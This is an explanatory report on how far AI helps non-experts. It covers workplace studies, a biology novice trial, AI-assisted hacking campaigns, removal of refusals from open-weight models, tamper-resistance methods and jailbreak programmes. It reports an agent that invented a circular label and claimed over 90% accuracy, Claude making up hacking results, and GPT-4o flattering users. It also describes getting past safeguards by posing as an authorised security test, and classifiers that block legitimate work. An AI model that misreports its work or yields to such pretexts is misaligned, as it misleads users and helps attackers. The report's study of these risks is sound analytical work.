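The best-known evidence that novices gain most comes from customer support. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,179 support agents whose company introduced an AI assistant in stages, which let them compare agents who had it with those who didn't. Agents with the assistant resolved about 14% more issues per hour, according to *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Newer and less skilled agents benefited most, while the most skilled gained little, as *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023) notes. The assistant seems to have spread the best agents' habits to the others.

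The result hasn't fully carried over to other companies. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, found that AI improved agents' conversations with customers but didn't resolve more of the customers' problems. It also disrupted the top agents' work. Pleasant conversations have some value, but a company that measured only customer sentiment could miss that it wasn't solving more problems.

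Support agents mostly deal with familiar problems and often find out quickly when an answer is wrong. In 2023, Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested less forgiving work by randomly giving some of 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group access to GPT-4. On creative business tasks that suited the model, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work of 40% higher quality, according to Business Data Solutions' *Dell’Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026).

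The researchers designed another task so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. Consultants had to combine a spreadsheet with interview notes to find the answer. Without AI, 84.5% of them found it, compared with 60.0% and 70.6% in the two groups with GPT-4. The model's answer misled many well-trained people on work that most of them could do alone.

GPT-4 is obsolete, and a current model might well solve that case. The study now matters mainly for its idea of a "jagged frontier", meaning a model can be excellent at one task and poor at another that looks equally hard. Better models can do more tasks, but users still can't easily tell which ones they will fail. Better models may even make failures harder to notice, because someone who has seen a hundred correct answers has less reason to check the next one.

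### More code than finished software

The most data comes from programming, though it mostly covers people who already program. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) counted the commits, or saved changes to a project, of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. Commits rose by 40% with tools that complete a line of code, 140% once developers also had interactive agents and 180% once they had agents that work on their own. Released software increased by only about 30%, according to Robeco's *Code vs. ship*.

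Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the steps that still depend on people. People have to decide what to build, test it and approve it, so faster coding leaves more work waiting at those steps. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. Zero would mean that one can't replace the other at all, so 0.25 means that more AI makes up for only a little missing human work. They also found moderately more new apps in four app marketplaces, but no increase in total usage. Some of these apps may be useful to a few people, which would barely change total usage, but there is no sign yet of a large increase in software that the public wants.

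Beginners may not gain the most from AI in programming. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2026) analysed over 30 million GitHub commits by about 160,000 developers. Experienced developers became more productive and moved into new kinds of programming, while those early in their careers showed no significant benefit. This is nearly the reverse of the customer-support result. A likely reason is that a support agent can use a suggested reply as it stands, while a developer has to judge how new code will affect the rest of the program.

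That judgement is especially important for security. A program that stores passwords badly can look and behave exactly like one that stores them well. Someone who has never programmed can see that a login page works but wouldn't know to test whether a stranger can get past it.

### Judging work you could not have done

Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, studied what happens when people can't assess an AI's output. They asked 20 professionals at a large technology company, including designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists, to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. Participants had 30 minutes and an AI agent to help them. The company had used the same data-science task to test job applicants, who had several days to do it.

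The task's data didn't record who had left the company, and the instructions said so. Working alone, the agent made up a "left the company" label from other columns, then used the same columns to predict it. If it labelled everyone with long working hours as a leaver, for example, it could "predict" departures from working hours almost perfectly without having learned anything about who leaves. Its report looked finished and claimed an accuracy of over 90%.

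Of the 15 participants who trained a model, 11 submitted one with this flaw. Two experts and no novices noticed that their model was circular. The novices' reports were more complete on average, but when asked to explain what they had built, novices scored 22% and experts 51%. Two designers submitted fully complete reports and scored zero. One of them had told the researchers that completing the task was different from completing it well.

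Expertise helped only when people used it. Three of the eight experts also scored zero, including one who left the work to several agents and ran out of time before reading the result. Experts who investigated the data often failed to finish. With 20 participants and a tight time limit, the study can't establish how common these outcomes are, and it is presented as a source of hypotheses. But it shows how the same tool can raise output and hide a basic error.

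Confidence was a poor guide to quality. People who trusted AI more at the start were much more confident in their results (a correlation of 0.68), but their reports were no better. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) found something similar when five physicians and ten lay people rated medical answers from three chatbots. The physicians saw clear differences in accuracy and potential harm, but the lay people liked all three about equally. This study is also small, but it suggests users may stay with a worse medical chatbot because they can't tell that another is better.

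People can sometimes check work they couldn't do themselves. Anyone can taste a meal, and a small business owner can see whether a spreadsheet matches the bank balance. The danger is greatest when a mistake stays hidden until much later, as with a bad clause in a lease or a flaw in a security system. Non-experts probably gain most from AI where errors show up quickly and do little damage.

An easy check catches errors only if someone does it. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, lawyers filed a brief that cited nonexistent court decisions generated by ChatGPT. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real and received a false confirmation. A search in a legal database would have exposed the error in minutes. The judge fined them $5,000. The following year, in *Kruse v. Karlen*, a Missouri court found that only two of the 24 cases cited by a man representing himself were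 genuine. The lawyers had the training and tools to find the mistake, but he may have had neither. The court caught the errors in both cases, but if a tenant relies on an invented rule in a letter to a landlord, no judge reads the letter first.

### An expert, or no help at all

Whether a mediocre answer is an improvement depends on what it replaces. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, less than a tenth of the average in rich countries, according to Agweyu and colleagues. A Nairobi patient whose clinical officer uses AI Consult isn't giving up a specialist to get it, and the model adds about four US cents to the price of a visit. But an Oxford participant with chest pain could have phoned a doctor in real life.

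Suppose a professional handles a problem correctly 90% of the time, a lay person with AI 60% and a lay person alone 40% (these numbers are invented). In a town of 100 people with no access to a professional, AI adds 20 correct outcomes. If all 100 could see a professional but use AI instead, there are 30 fewer correct outcomes. The gains and losses cancel out when 40 people use AI instead of a professional (40 × 0.3 = 12 lost) and 60 use it when they would otherwise have had no help (60 × 0.2 = 12 gained). Wide access therefore does more good where experts are scarce, even if the model is equally reliable everywhere.

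The 20-point gain in that example is optimistic. Lay people in the Oxford study did no better with AI than with a search engine, and if the gain were zero, nothing would offset the losses from patients who used a chatbot instead of seeing a doctor. A better model or a better-designed conversation could produce a real gain. The calculation also treats all mistakes alike, though a person who wrongly stays at home with a brain haemorrhage is harmed far more than one who makes an unnecessary appointment.

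Researchers know little about how often people use AI in place of a professional and how often they use it when they would otherwise have no help. *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, a trial with 6,360 participants, could at least provide some of the missing accuracy figures. It compares lay people using DeepSeek with lay people using a search engine, with the model alone and with doctors' decisions. The trial ended in July 2025, but its results don't seem to be public yet.

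## How far does AI help non-experts do dangerous expert work?

Lay people who ask a chatbot about their symptoms often fail to benefit from the medical information it can provide. Someone with no training who wants to make a biological weapon or break into a company's network might have the same trouble using a chatbot's help, which would protect everyone else.

Researchers have studied how much AI helps non-experts by running trials in which novices practise harmless versions of dangerous work, and by examining records of real attacks. The largest public laboratory trial is in biology, while the clearest attack records come from hacking. The two fields differ enough that results in one are a poor basis for predicting results in the other.

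### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps novices learn the skills needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The 153 participants, recruited around Boston, were mostly undergraduates and had at most two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. Half came from biological fields, so many knew some theory. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, they had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, working with a type of virus that researchers commonly use to carry genes.

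Researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Neither group received training in the techniques. Participants knew what they had to produce, but had to find a method themselves and choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

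The main measure was whether someone completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%).

The rest of the data looks slightly better for AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group did it about six days sooner. A gap in success rates that large would appear by chance about 6% of the time if AI made no difference. The researchers also tracked 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

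Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks in the trial (the other two were using a pipette accurately and measuring RNA). They estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20% of novices could do a task with the internet alone, that would mean about 28% could do it with AI, with an interval from 15% to 52%. The researchers chose this analysis only after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had planned in advance.

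### What the trial could have missed

Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, but the tasks were much harder than expected. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion (a rise from 6.6% to about 12%). By a rough standard calculation, a trial would need more than 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size.

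A doubling would matter a great deal if the product were a pandemic virus. We can't tell from the trial whether AI has that effect. The trial is better evidence against a very large effect, since even an effect at the top of the pooled interval would fall well short of turning most novices into competent virologists.

Real attackers would face different conditions. The trial gave participants a laboratory and all the materials, simplified some of the work and let them do each task separately. But it also banned them from studying at home or asking anyone for help, and it ended after eight weeks. A patient attacker with a friend who knows some biology might do better than any of the participants. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

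Zhang argues that tests of dangerous abilities often leave such assumptions unstated, and proposes that developers specify their assumed attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, equipment, money and time. The trial covers one fairly narrow case involving a person with little practical experience, excellent equipment, no helpers and two months.

The models have also improved since then. The trial began with Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, among others, and GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes Opus 4 as well below the level needed to meaningfully help a skilled user with dangerous biological research. The company can no longer give that assurance about its current models. Zhang reports that it had already said in February that it could not confidently rule out Opus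 4.6 helping "moderately-resourced state programs" to develop weapons of mass destruction.

These statements are about skilled people, and failing to rule out a danger isn't the same as finding it. We can't tell from them how many of the 153 novices would succeed with a 2026 model, and only another trial could answer that properly. Newer models should make fewer of the factual errors that held participants back, but it is less clear how much they would help with the work people do by hand.

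### Why written tests overstate what novices can do

Developers usually begin by testing the model alone on written questions, and the best models outscore human experts on several of these tests. According to Hong and colleagues, earlier studies with human participants mostly asked them to plan an experiment in writing or find information. Those done in a laboratory tended to be short or involve at most ten people. A study done at a computer can show whether AI helps someone write a convincing plan, but not whether that person can carry it out.

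Experts write most test questions and include the details and technical terms that a model needs. Novices may leave these out, as patients did in the Oxford study. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices also may not know what to ask next.

Participants with AI also struggled to recognise wrong answers. The models often produced incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. As a result, although these participants ordered their first materials sooner than the internet group, they got the order right about as often. A trained biologist would probably have caught many of these mistakes.

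Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Watching someone handle cells seems to have taught them more about the physical work than reading instructions did. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph to the model, and people who used the models more did no better at growing cells. The AI group's faith in AI fell between the second and eighth weeks, while people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them.

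Hands-on work isn't always as hard as experts expect, though. Hong and colleagues expected growing cells to be difficult because people normally learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group managed it. Novices might also get more from AI if it could guide them visually, and the researchers suggest using augmented reality to overlay instructions on what a person sees.

The gap between written tests and practice should be smaller in hacking, because the work takes place on a computer. An AI agent, a program that uses a model to carry out a series of steps, can often do the work itself instead of explaining it to a novice. Government tests of what models can do unaided are therefore more informative about hacking than about laboratory work. For the same reason, a failed biology trial is weak evidence about whether a novice could direct a cyberattack.

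### What AI adds for people who can already hack

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a well-resourced Chinese state group. Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work, from searching for weaknesses to sorting stolen data. People chose the targets and approved the important steps. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. A handful of the intrusions succeeded.

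The 80 to 90% figure describes how the group divided the work, not what it would have achieved without AI. A state intelligence service can hire hackers, and Claude mainly gave this one more labour. People still did the remaining 10 to 20%, which included judging whether to believe the results. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work. An experienced hacker can check such a claim quickly, but a novice may not know how.

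AI can save attackers labour, which lets existing attackers hit more targets. If it also supplies the knowledge an attack requires, people who could not attack anyone before can start.

Anthropic believes that both are happening. Its September 2026 report describes misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, and one of the report's headings is "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". The table lists four of the report's hacking cases.

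| Attackers | Signs of existing skill | What AI added | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking spies | Methods and targets consistent with a known state group | Changed malicious software automatically when security products detected it | Targeted more than 20 organisations |
| Suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters | Part of an established data-theft operation | Found its way around unfamiliar systems and did nearly all the work in some thefts | One affiliate took data belonging to about 200 organisations through a single supplier |
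| Chinese-speaking group that included two computing students | One had been an intern at a security company | Searched for unknown software flaws around the clock | Targeted about 50 organisations |
| One French-speaking political activist | Unclear | Wrote attack tools and managed several agents at once | Got into at least 14 of 42 targets |

The activist is the closest of the four to a non-expert. Anthropic presents the case as an example of AI turning "low-level" political hackers into a serious threat. One person ran a month-long campaign using stolen access to AI services, and built a website that let people look up supporters of a political movement by name. That would once have taken a team. But we can't tell from the campaign how well this person could already program or hack, and we have no similar activist who worked without AI for comparison.

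The ShinyHunters cases are better evidence that AI replaces some knowledge. Operators often gave Claude a general goal and left it to work out an unfamiliar system that they may not have understood. But they were experienced criminals who knew what to steal and how to sell it. Together, the cases are strong evidence that AI saves labour and weaker evidence that it lets complete beginners carry out serious attacks.

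AI can be dangerous just by saving attackers labour. Anthropic points out that when attacks take less work, victims who previously weren't worth the effort become worth targeting. Most of the techniques were familiar, such as stealing passwords and exploiting outdated software.

However, more activity doesn't always bring more harm, partly because AI can write propaganda without attracting readers to it. A French advertising company used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages, but most drew little visible response from real readers.

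Outsiders can check some of this. Microsoft published a report in July 2026 on one of the Russian group's methods, and earlier public reporting fits Anthropic's identification of the group. But the evidence for how much Claude contributed comes from Anthropic's own records. The company has reasons to stress the danger of AI and its own vigilance, though publishing cases of criminals using its product is also embarrassing.

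### Working scientists, not beginners

The same report contains five cases of possible biological misuse, all involving working scientists. Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm. It was worried because they hid their location or purpose while using Claude for research that could serve either medicine or weapons.

One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about a bird flu project. Safeguards on Anthropic's stronger models blocked this kind of work, so all the conversations took place on its weakest models. Anthropic judged that these models had provided mostly clerical help with data analysis and study planning. In another case, a customer of an unauthorised reseller used the much stronger Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application on pox viruses in about an hour.

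These scientists had the laboratory training that the Boston novices lacked, so the cases are mainly about AI saving experts time. Anthropic also examined 30 days of activity linked to state institutions that it considers adversarial. It found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic does not see its cases as a sign that an AI-assisted biological attack is imminent.

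The report focuses on scientists partly because of how Anthropic designed its safeguards. Its biology classifier was meant to keep novices away from information about known weapons. It was not meant to stop research on new compounds, so the two cases involving toxins went largely unblocked. A novice blocked at the first question would not have made an interesting case study, so the lack of novices in the report may mean that few tried, that the safeguards stopped them, or that Anthropic found other cases more worth publishing.

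### The attack on Taiwan's government

In August 2026 the Israeli security company Dream described a hacking campaign in which AI agents attacked an Asian government. A person familiar with the incident told the Financial Times that the target was Taiwan. Tom's Hardware reported in *Suspected China-linked hackers used AI...* that up to eight agents worked at once over four days in early July. They mapped 21 government systems, broke into at least 85 user accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. The operators then targeted the nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies.

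The day after Dream's announcement, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed that overseas hackers had used AI agents against government agencies in July, according to Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026). The Straits Times' *Taiwan says it was targeted in AI-driven hacking campaign in July* reported that the ministry described a mixture of manual work and AI agents. The ministry did not mention China, and Dream declined to share its data with Reuters. Taiwan has confirmed that the attack involved AI, but not that it was fully autonomous.

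Nobody has publicly identified the attackers, so their skill is hard to judge. They wrote to each other in Simplified Chinese, and Dream thought a connection to China highly likely. When one method failed, the agents looked for another online, which suggests they supplied some knowledge as well as labour. But they succeeded mostly because of basic security mistakes, including passwords based on employee numbers. Collin Hogue-Spears of the security company Black Duck said in TechRadar's *World-first autonomous ‘end-to-end’ AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers* (2026) that the agents had "invented nothing new".

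Tom's Hardware reported that Dream could not determine which model the attackers used, so it is unclear whether the model was open-weight. The attackers used two open-source agents, Hermes and OpenClaw, which plan the steps and pass requests to a model that can be open or closed. TechRadar refers to eight open-source models, but it seems to have confused models with agents.

They got past its safeguards by claiming to be running an authorised security test, much as the Chinese group had done with Claude in 2025. Someone with the weights could have removed the refusals instead. This is a small hint that they used a closed model or an unaltered open one, and the case doesn't show what open weights add.

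### The misuse nobody sees

The Taiwan campaign became known because Dream found an online archive containing 1,395 of the attackers' files. A similar case followed in Thailand, where someone left a Hermes agent to work unattended in a July intrusion at the finance ministry, according to the AI Incident Database. Researchers discovered the intrusion from 585 files in exposed folders on a server in Hong Kong, according to a security company's blog post by Clark. More careful attackers would not have left either set of files publicly accessible.

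The provider of a closed model can search its own records instead of waiting for an attacker to make that kind of mistake. Nobody has equivalent records for models that people run on their own machines. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, Z.AI acknowledged this loss of control when it announced GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with strong hacking abilities.

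This makes closed models look more heavily misused, relative to open models, than they are. If 100 attackers used a closed model and another 100 used open models on private computers, the closed model's provider might catch 40, while careless mistakes might expose two of the others. The public would then hear of 20 times as many cases involving the closed model, even though the same number of people misused each kind.

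Closed providers also miss much of the misuse of their models. Anthropic observes that people who openly state a harmful purpose are often not very sophisticated, while skilled ones make their requests look legitimate. Some customers reach Claude through services that don't retain their conversations. Anthropic also says the cases it publishes are not typical, because it picks the most notable and novel ones. A beginner who asks for help with an attack and makes no progress is unlikely to appear in a threat report, so we can't use the published cases to estimate what share of misuse involves beginners.

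Blocking a user can also move the misuse somewhere less visible. One platform for life scientists was designed so that requests Claude would refuse went to a more permissive model from another company. Anthropic could not see that model's answers or judge their quality.

Sometimes even the users don't know which model they are using. Anthropic alleges that over ten days Moonshot AI forwarded to Claude almost 300,000 requests from customers who believed they were using Kimi. Anthropic also found a reseller whose customers paid for Claude and got a different model. An investigator who recovers an attacker's files could therefore easily blame the wrong model.

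In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues based their judgement about open models and hacking partly on a lack of known cases. That lack is weak evidence that such attacks are rare, given how investigators found the attacks in Taiwan and Thailand.

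## Can protections last in a model that anyone can modify?

The hackers who attacked Taiwan's government had to lie to get past an AI model's safeguards, but people who download a model can remove its refusals and switch off any filter that comes with it. Researchers are therefore looking for protections that would keep working even after users modify the model.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that people can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data. Developers can therefore only hope to make tampering so laborious that few people manage it.

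### How easily people remove refusals

Removing a model's refusals used to take an expert, but free software now does it automatically, sometimes within minutes. In May 2026, Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models altered by one popular method, up from about 600 in 2024, according to *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR story on WXXI News.

That is a count of models, not of people misusing them. Some people use altered models for security research, and police may use them to simulate terrorist attacks. But someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have researched explosives with an "uncensored" AI. Samuel Hunter, who studies terrorism at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, worries less about the information these models provide than about the encouragement. Some respond to a plan to build a bomb in a cheerful tone, which could push an isolated person closer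 to carrying it out.

Removing refusals matters more in a more capable model. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues stripped the safeguards from models with between 0.5 billion and 405 billion parameters and measured how much more dangerous ability the models showed. The increase was greater in larger models. If this pattern continues, the safety of each new generation of open-weight models will depend more on protections that people can remove.

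Removable safeguards are still useful to honest users, who have no reason to remove them. Mistral, for example, has released Shieldstral, a small open-weight classifier that checks text and images against rules written in plain language. A school that runs its own chatbot could add a similar classifier to protect its pupils, but this would not stop a malicious user with a private copy of the same model.

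### Weak refusals in unaltered models

Some open-weight models refuse few requests even before anyone alters them. The non-profit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, on tasks in offensive hacking and dual-use biology. The model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test.

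The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) got a more mixed result in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The model refused most of 30 hacking requests that stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, but none of ten tasks that involved writing working attacks on software flaws without stating such a purpose. The wording of SaferAI's tasks probably explains much of the difference. Refusals like these may stop someone who states a malicious purpose, but an attacker can easily leave it out.

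GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models CAISI tested, though less often than other Chinese ones. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 from the downloaded weights, while the American models had their outside filters switched on. This is a fair comparison of what an attacker would face, but weaker evidence of how well Z.ai trained its model to refuse. Because CAISI left the model's refusals in place, it describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

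In September, Anthropic tested the next version, GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. None of these techniques worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. The unaltered GLM-5.3 refused harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's models did, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. After Anthropic modified the model to remove its refusals, the refusal rate fell to 6%, or 14% for the lighter Flash version.

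Anthropic competes with Z.ai and so has a stake in this finding, but CAISI had already seen a similar weakness in GLM-5.2. The full GLM-5.3 needs an enormous amount of computing power to run at a useful speed. For now, that requirement may limit misuse by individuals more than the model's refusals do.

### Training a model to resist tampering

Refusals are easy to remove partly because fine-tuning rarely changes what a model knows. In a 2023 paper, Jain and colleagues describe fine-tuning as adding a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain underneath. A little more training can bring those abilities back.

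Developers can try to build protections deeper into the model. Circuit breaking trains the model to scramble its internal processing of dangerous topics while leaving its processing of harmless ones alone. In latent adversarial training, developers go further by disturbing the model's internal activity to provoke bad behaviour, then training the model not to produce it.

So far, neither method has held up for long. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reviewed earlier tests and found that attackers could consistently undo existing techniques within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, often fewer. A step is one small adjustment of the weights, and several hundred is a short training run. Another method, TAR, also made models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks.

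Fine-tuning on harmless data can accidentally break these protections, just as it can weaken ordinary safety training. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned models on Wikipedia text, circuit breaking quickly stopped working.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

It should be harder to recover knowledge that a model never had. O'Brien and colleagues at the non-profit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford tested this by removing material related to biological threats from a model's training data.

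Their filter first searches each document for terms from a list. About 92% of the documents in the main training data had too few of these terms to need a closer look. A small AI classifier can then check the rest and pick out those to remove. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and discarded every document the list had flagged, which also removed a lot of harmless biology text.

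O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). To measure dangerous knowledge, they used questions about related but harmless biology. A model could score 46% on the standard version of this test by always choosing the longest of four answers. They therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and also tried a format that didn't show the choices together. In that second format, the models trained on filtered data did no better than chance. These models showed no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

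The researchers then attacked the models in several ways.

| Attack | Filtered training data | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text | Held | Stopped working quickly |
| Up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on text related to biological threats | Largely held | Failed much sooner |
| Giving the model a passage that contains the answer | Failed | Held |
| Fine-tuning and supplying the passage together | Failed | Failed |

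Filtering withstood more than ten times as much hostile fine-tuning as the earlier methods, but the longest attack took only about 17 hours on two high-end Nvidia chips. A well-funded group could afford far more computing time, and the experiment doesn't show how much more it would need to overcome the protection.

The failure in the third row may be more serious, because it requires no change to the weights. A filtered model can still read a scientific paper and answer questions about it. O'Brien and colleagues argue that the model adds little if someone can find the information with a search tool. This is partly true, but the Boston novices also struggled to tell good instructions from bad ones, and a model that could explain the right paper might help with that.

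Combining filtering with circuit breaking gave better protection than either alone, but the combination still failed against the attack in the last row. Teaching models false information about biological threats did not clearly improve on filtering, and further training on the false documents often increased the filtered models' scores on the test.

Filtering also might not work as well in the models people worry about most. Mistral Large 4 has about 145 times as many parameters as the models in the experiment. Casper and colleagues note that larger models, which learn more from each example, might need much more thorough filtering. A model might also infer dangerous facts from harmless ones. A developer may not discover that a filter has failed until the end of a long training run, and correcting the mistake could mean training the model again.

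Filtering training data seems to work best on whole fields of technical knowledge. It has done less to stop models from using toxic language or complying with harmful requests. Nobody knows how well it would work for hacking, because fixing security flaws takes much of the same knowledge as exploiting them. Removing all of that knowledge would probably make a model worse at writing secure software.

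Medical researchers might also complain that a model knows little virology. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the provider of a closed model could solve this by giving trusted users access to a database of the missing material. The model's ability to use information it is given, which undermines filtering in an open-weight model, would then be an advantage.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge in a separate part

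Anthropic and the software company AE Studio have worked on modular training, which aims to confine dangerous knowledge to one part of a model instead of keeping it out. A developer could then publish the rest of the weights and keep that part for vetted users. With filtering, the developer would have to train two models to do this.

At best, though, the published version would protect against malicious users as well as a well-filtered model does, because they could still supply the missing information or fine-tune the model on it. The separation would also have to be nearly complete, because any dangerous knowledge that ended up in the rest of the model would be published with it.

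### Testing the worst case before release

If no protection is certain to last, a developer can at least test what people could do with the model once the protection is gone. Before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, then tested the result. Tse and colleagues recommend judging open models this way.

By Zhang's account, OpenAI concluded that the release could add new biological capabilities but published the weights anyway. The addition was probably small, because other open-weight models had done about as well on the practical biology test. According to Casper and colleagues, OpenAI also found that one version of data filtering was ineffective on gpt-oss. This doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because the details of a filter matter a great deal, but it is a reason to test a larger filtered model with attacks before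 assuming that the filter works.

OpenAI has more money and expertise than most attackers, which makes its test fairly demanding. But the test used the methods of 2025, and attackers can keep improving theirs for as long as copies of the model exist. When Casper and colleagues wrote, people were downloading the larger version of gpt-oss more than 3 million times a month, so OpenAI could not have corrected a mistake in its assessment by withdrawing the model. David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the research institute Mila, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

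A worst-case test is also useful only if the developer is willing to withhold a model that fails. According to The Next Web, Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, so outsiders can't tell what test result, if any, would have stopped its release.

### Closed models fail too, but their providers can repair them

Safeguards on closed models also fail fairly often. When the non-profit FAR.AI tested Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google and Grok 4.5 from xAI, it discovered hundreds of "universal" jailbreaks, ways of prompting that get past safeguards on a wide range of requests. WXXI News reported that people have used popular chatbots to plan mass violence and create sexual deepfakes of children despite the chatbots' guardrails.

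When access is restricted, the provider can repair the one model everyone uses. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. The people at risk were ordinary users, so central repair can help with a model's mistakes as well as deliberate misuse.

A provider can also adjust safeguards before anything goes wrong. Anthropic gave Fable 5's classifiers a larger "safety margin" than it gave those for earlier models, so they block some requests that are probably harmless in order to catch more of the dangerous ones. As a result, some honest users can't get help with legitimate work. Anthropic's list of uses that the classifiers shouldn't block includes taking apart malicious software and responding to an attack, which is the sort of work that closed models blocked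 at Hugging Face.

Developers can fix a jailbreak only if they know about it, and a person who discovers one may prefer to keep using it quietly. Anthropic has set up a programme for security researchers to report jailbreaks of Fable 5 and has drafted a scale from 0 to 4 for rating them. The rating depends on how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it.

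A jailbreak can become less serious over time. Anthropic gives the example of one that lets a model find Log4Shell, a software flaw. This would have been serious in December 2021, assuming no other tool could find the flaw, but it would score zero today because every security scanner detects it.

Anthropic applies similar reasoning to its classifiers. It wants to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models can't find, but it sees a benefit in letting Fable 5 find and fix flaws those models can also find. The limit on Fable 5 should therefore loosen as open-weight models improve.

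## What has restricting access achieved so far?

If open-weight models keep catching up with closed ones, restricting access to a model only delays the misuse of its abilities. The delay is worth more if it is long and if people use it to strengthen their defences. Most of the evidence so far concerns hacking and may not apply to other dangerous work, such as in biology.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

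Testers can estimate how far an open-weight model lags behind closed models by finding an older closed model with a similar test score and counting the months between the two releases. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) did this in July 2026 for two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at 4 to 7 months. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

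AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or working out what software does without seeing its source code. Eighteen of the tasks suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, while eight normally require a specialist with at least ten years' experience. The second test, which AISI calls "The Last Ones", was a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The model has to plan and carry out all 32 steps by itself, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

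The US government's testers at CAISI examined GLM-5.2 separately. The table gives the closed models that came closest to each open-weight one.

| Open-weight model | Test | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI: 70 short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI: 70 short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI: simulated network attack | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
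| GLM-5.2 | CAISI: hacking tests combined | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI: tests in all subjects combined | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |

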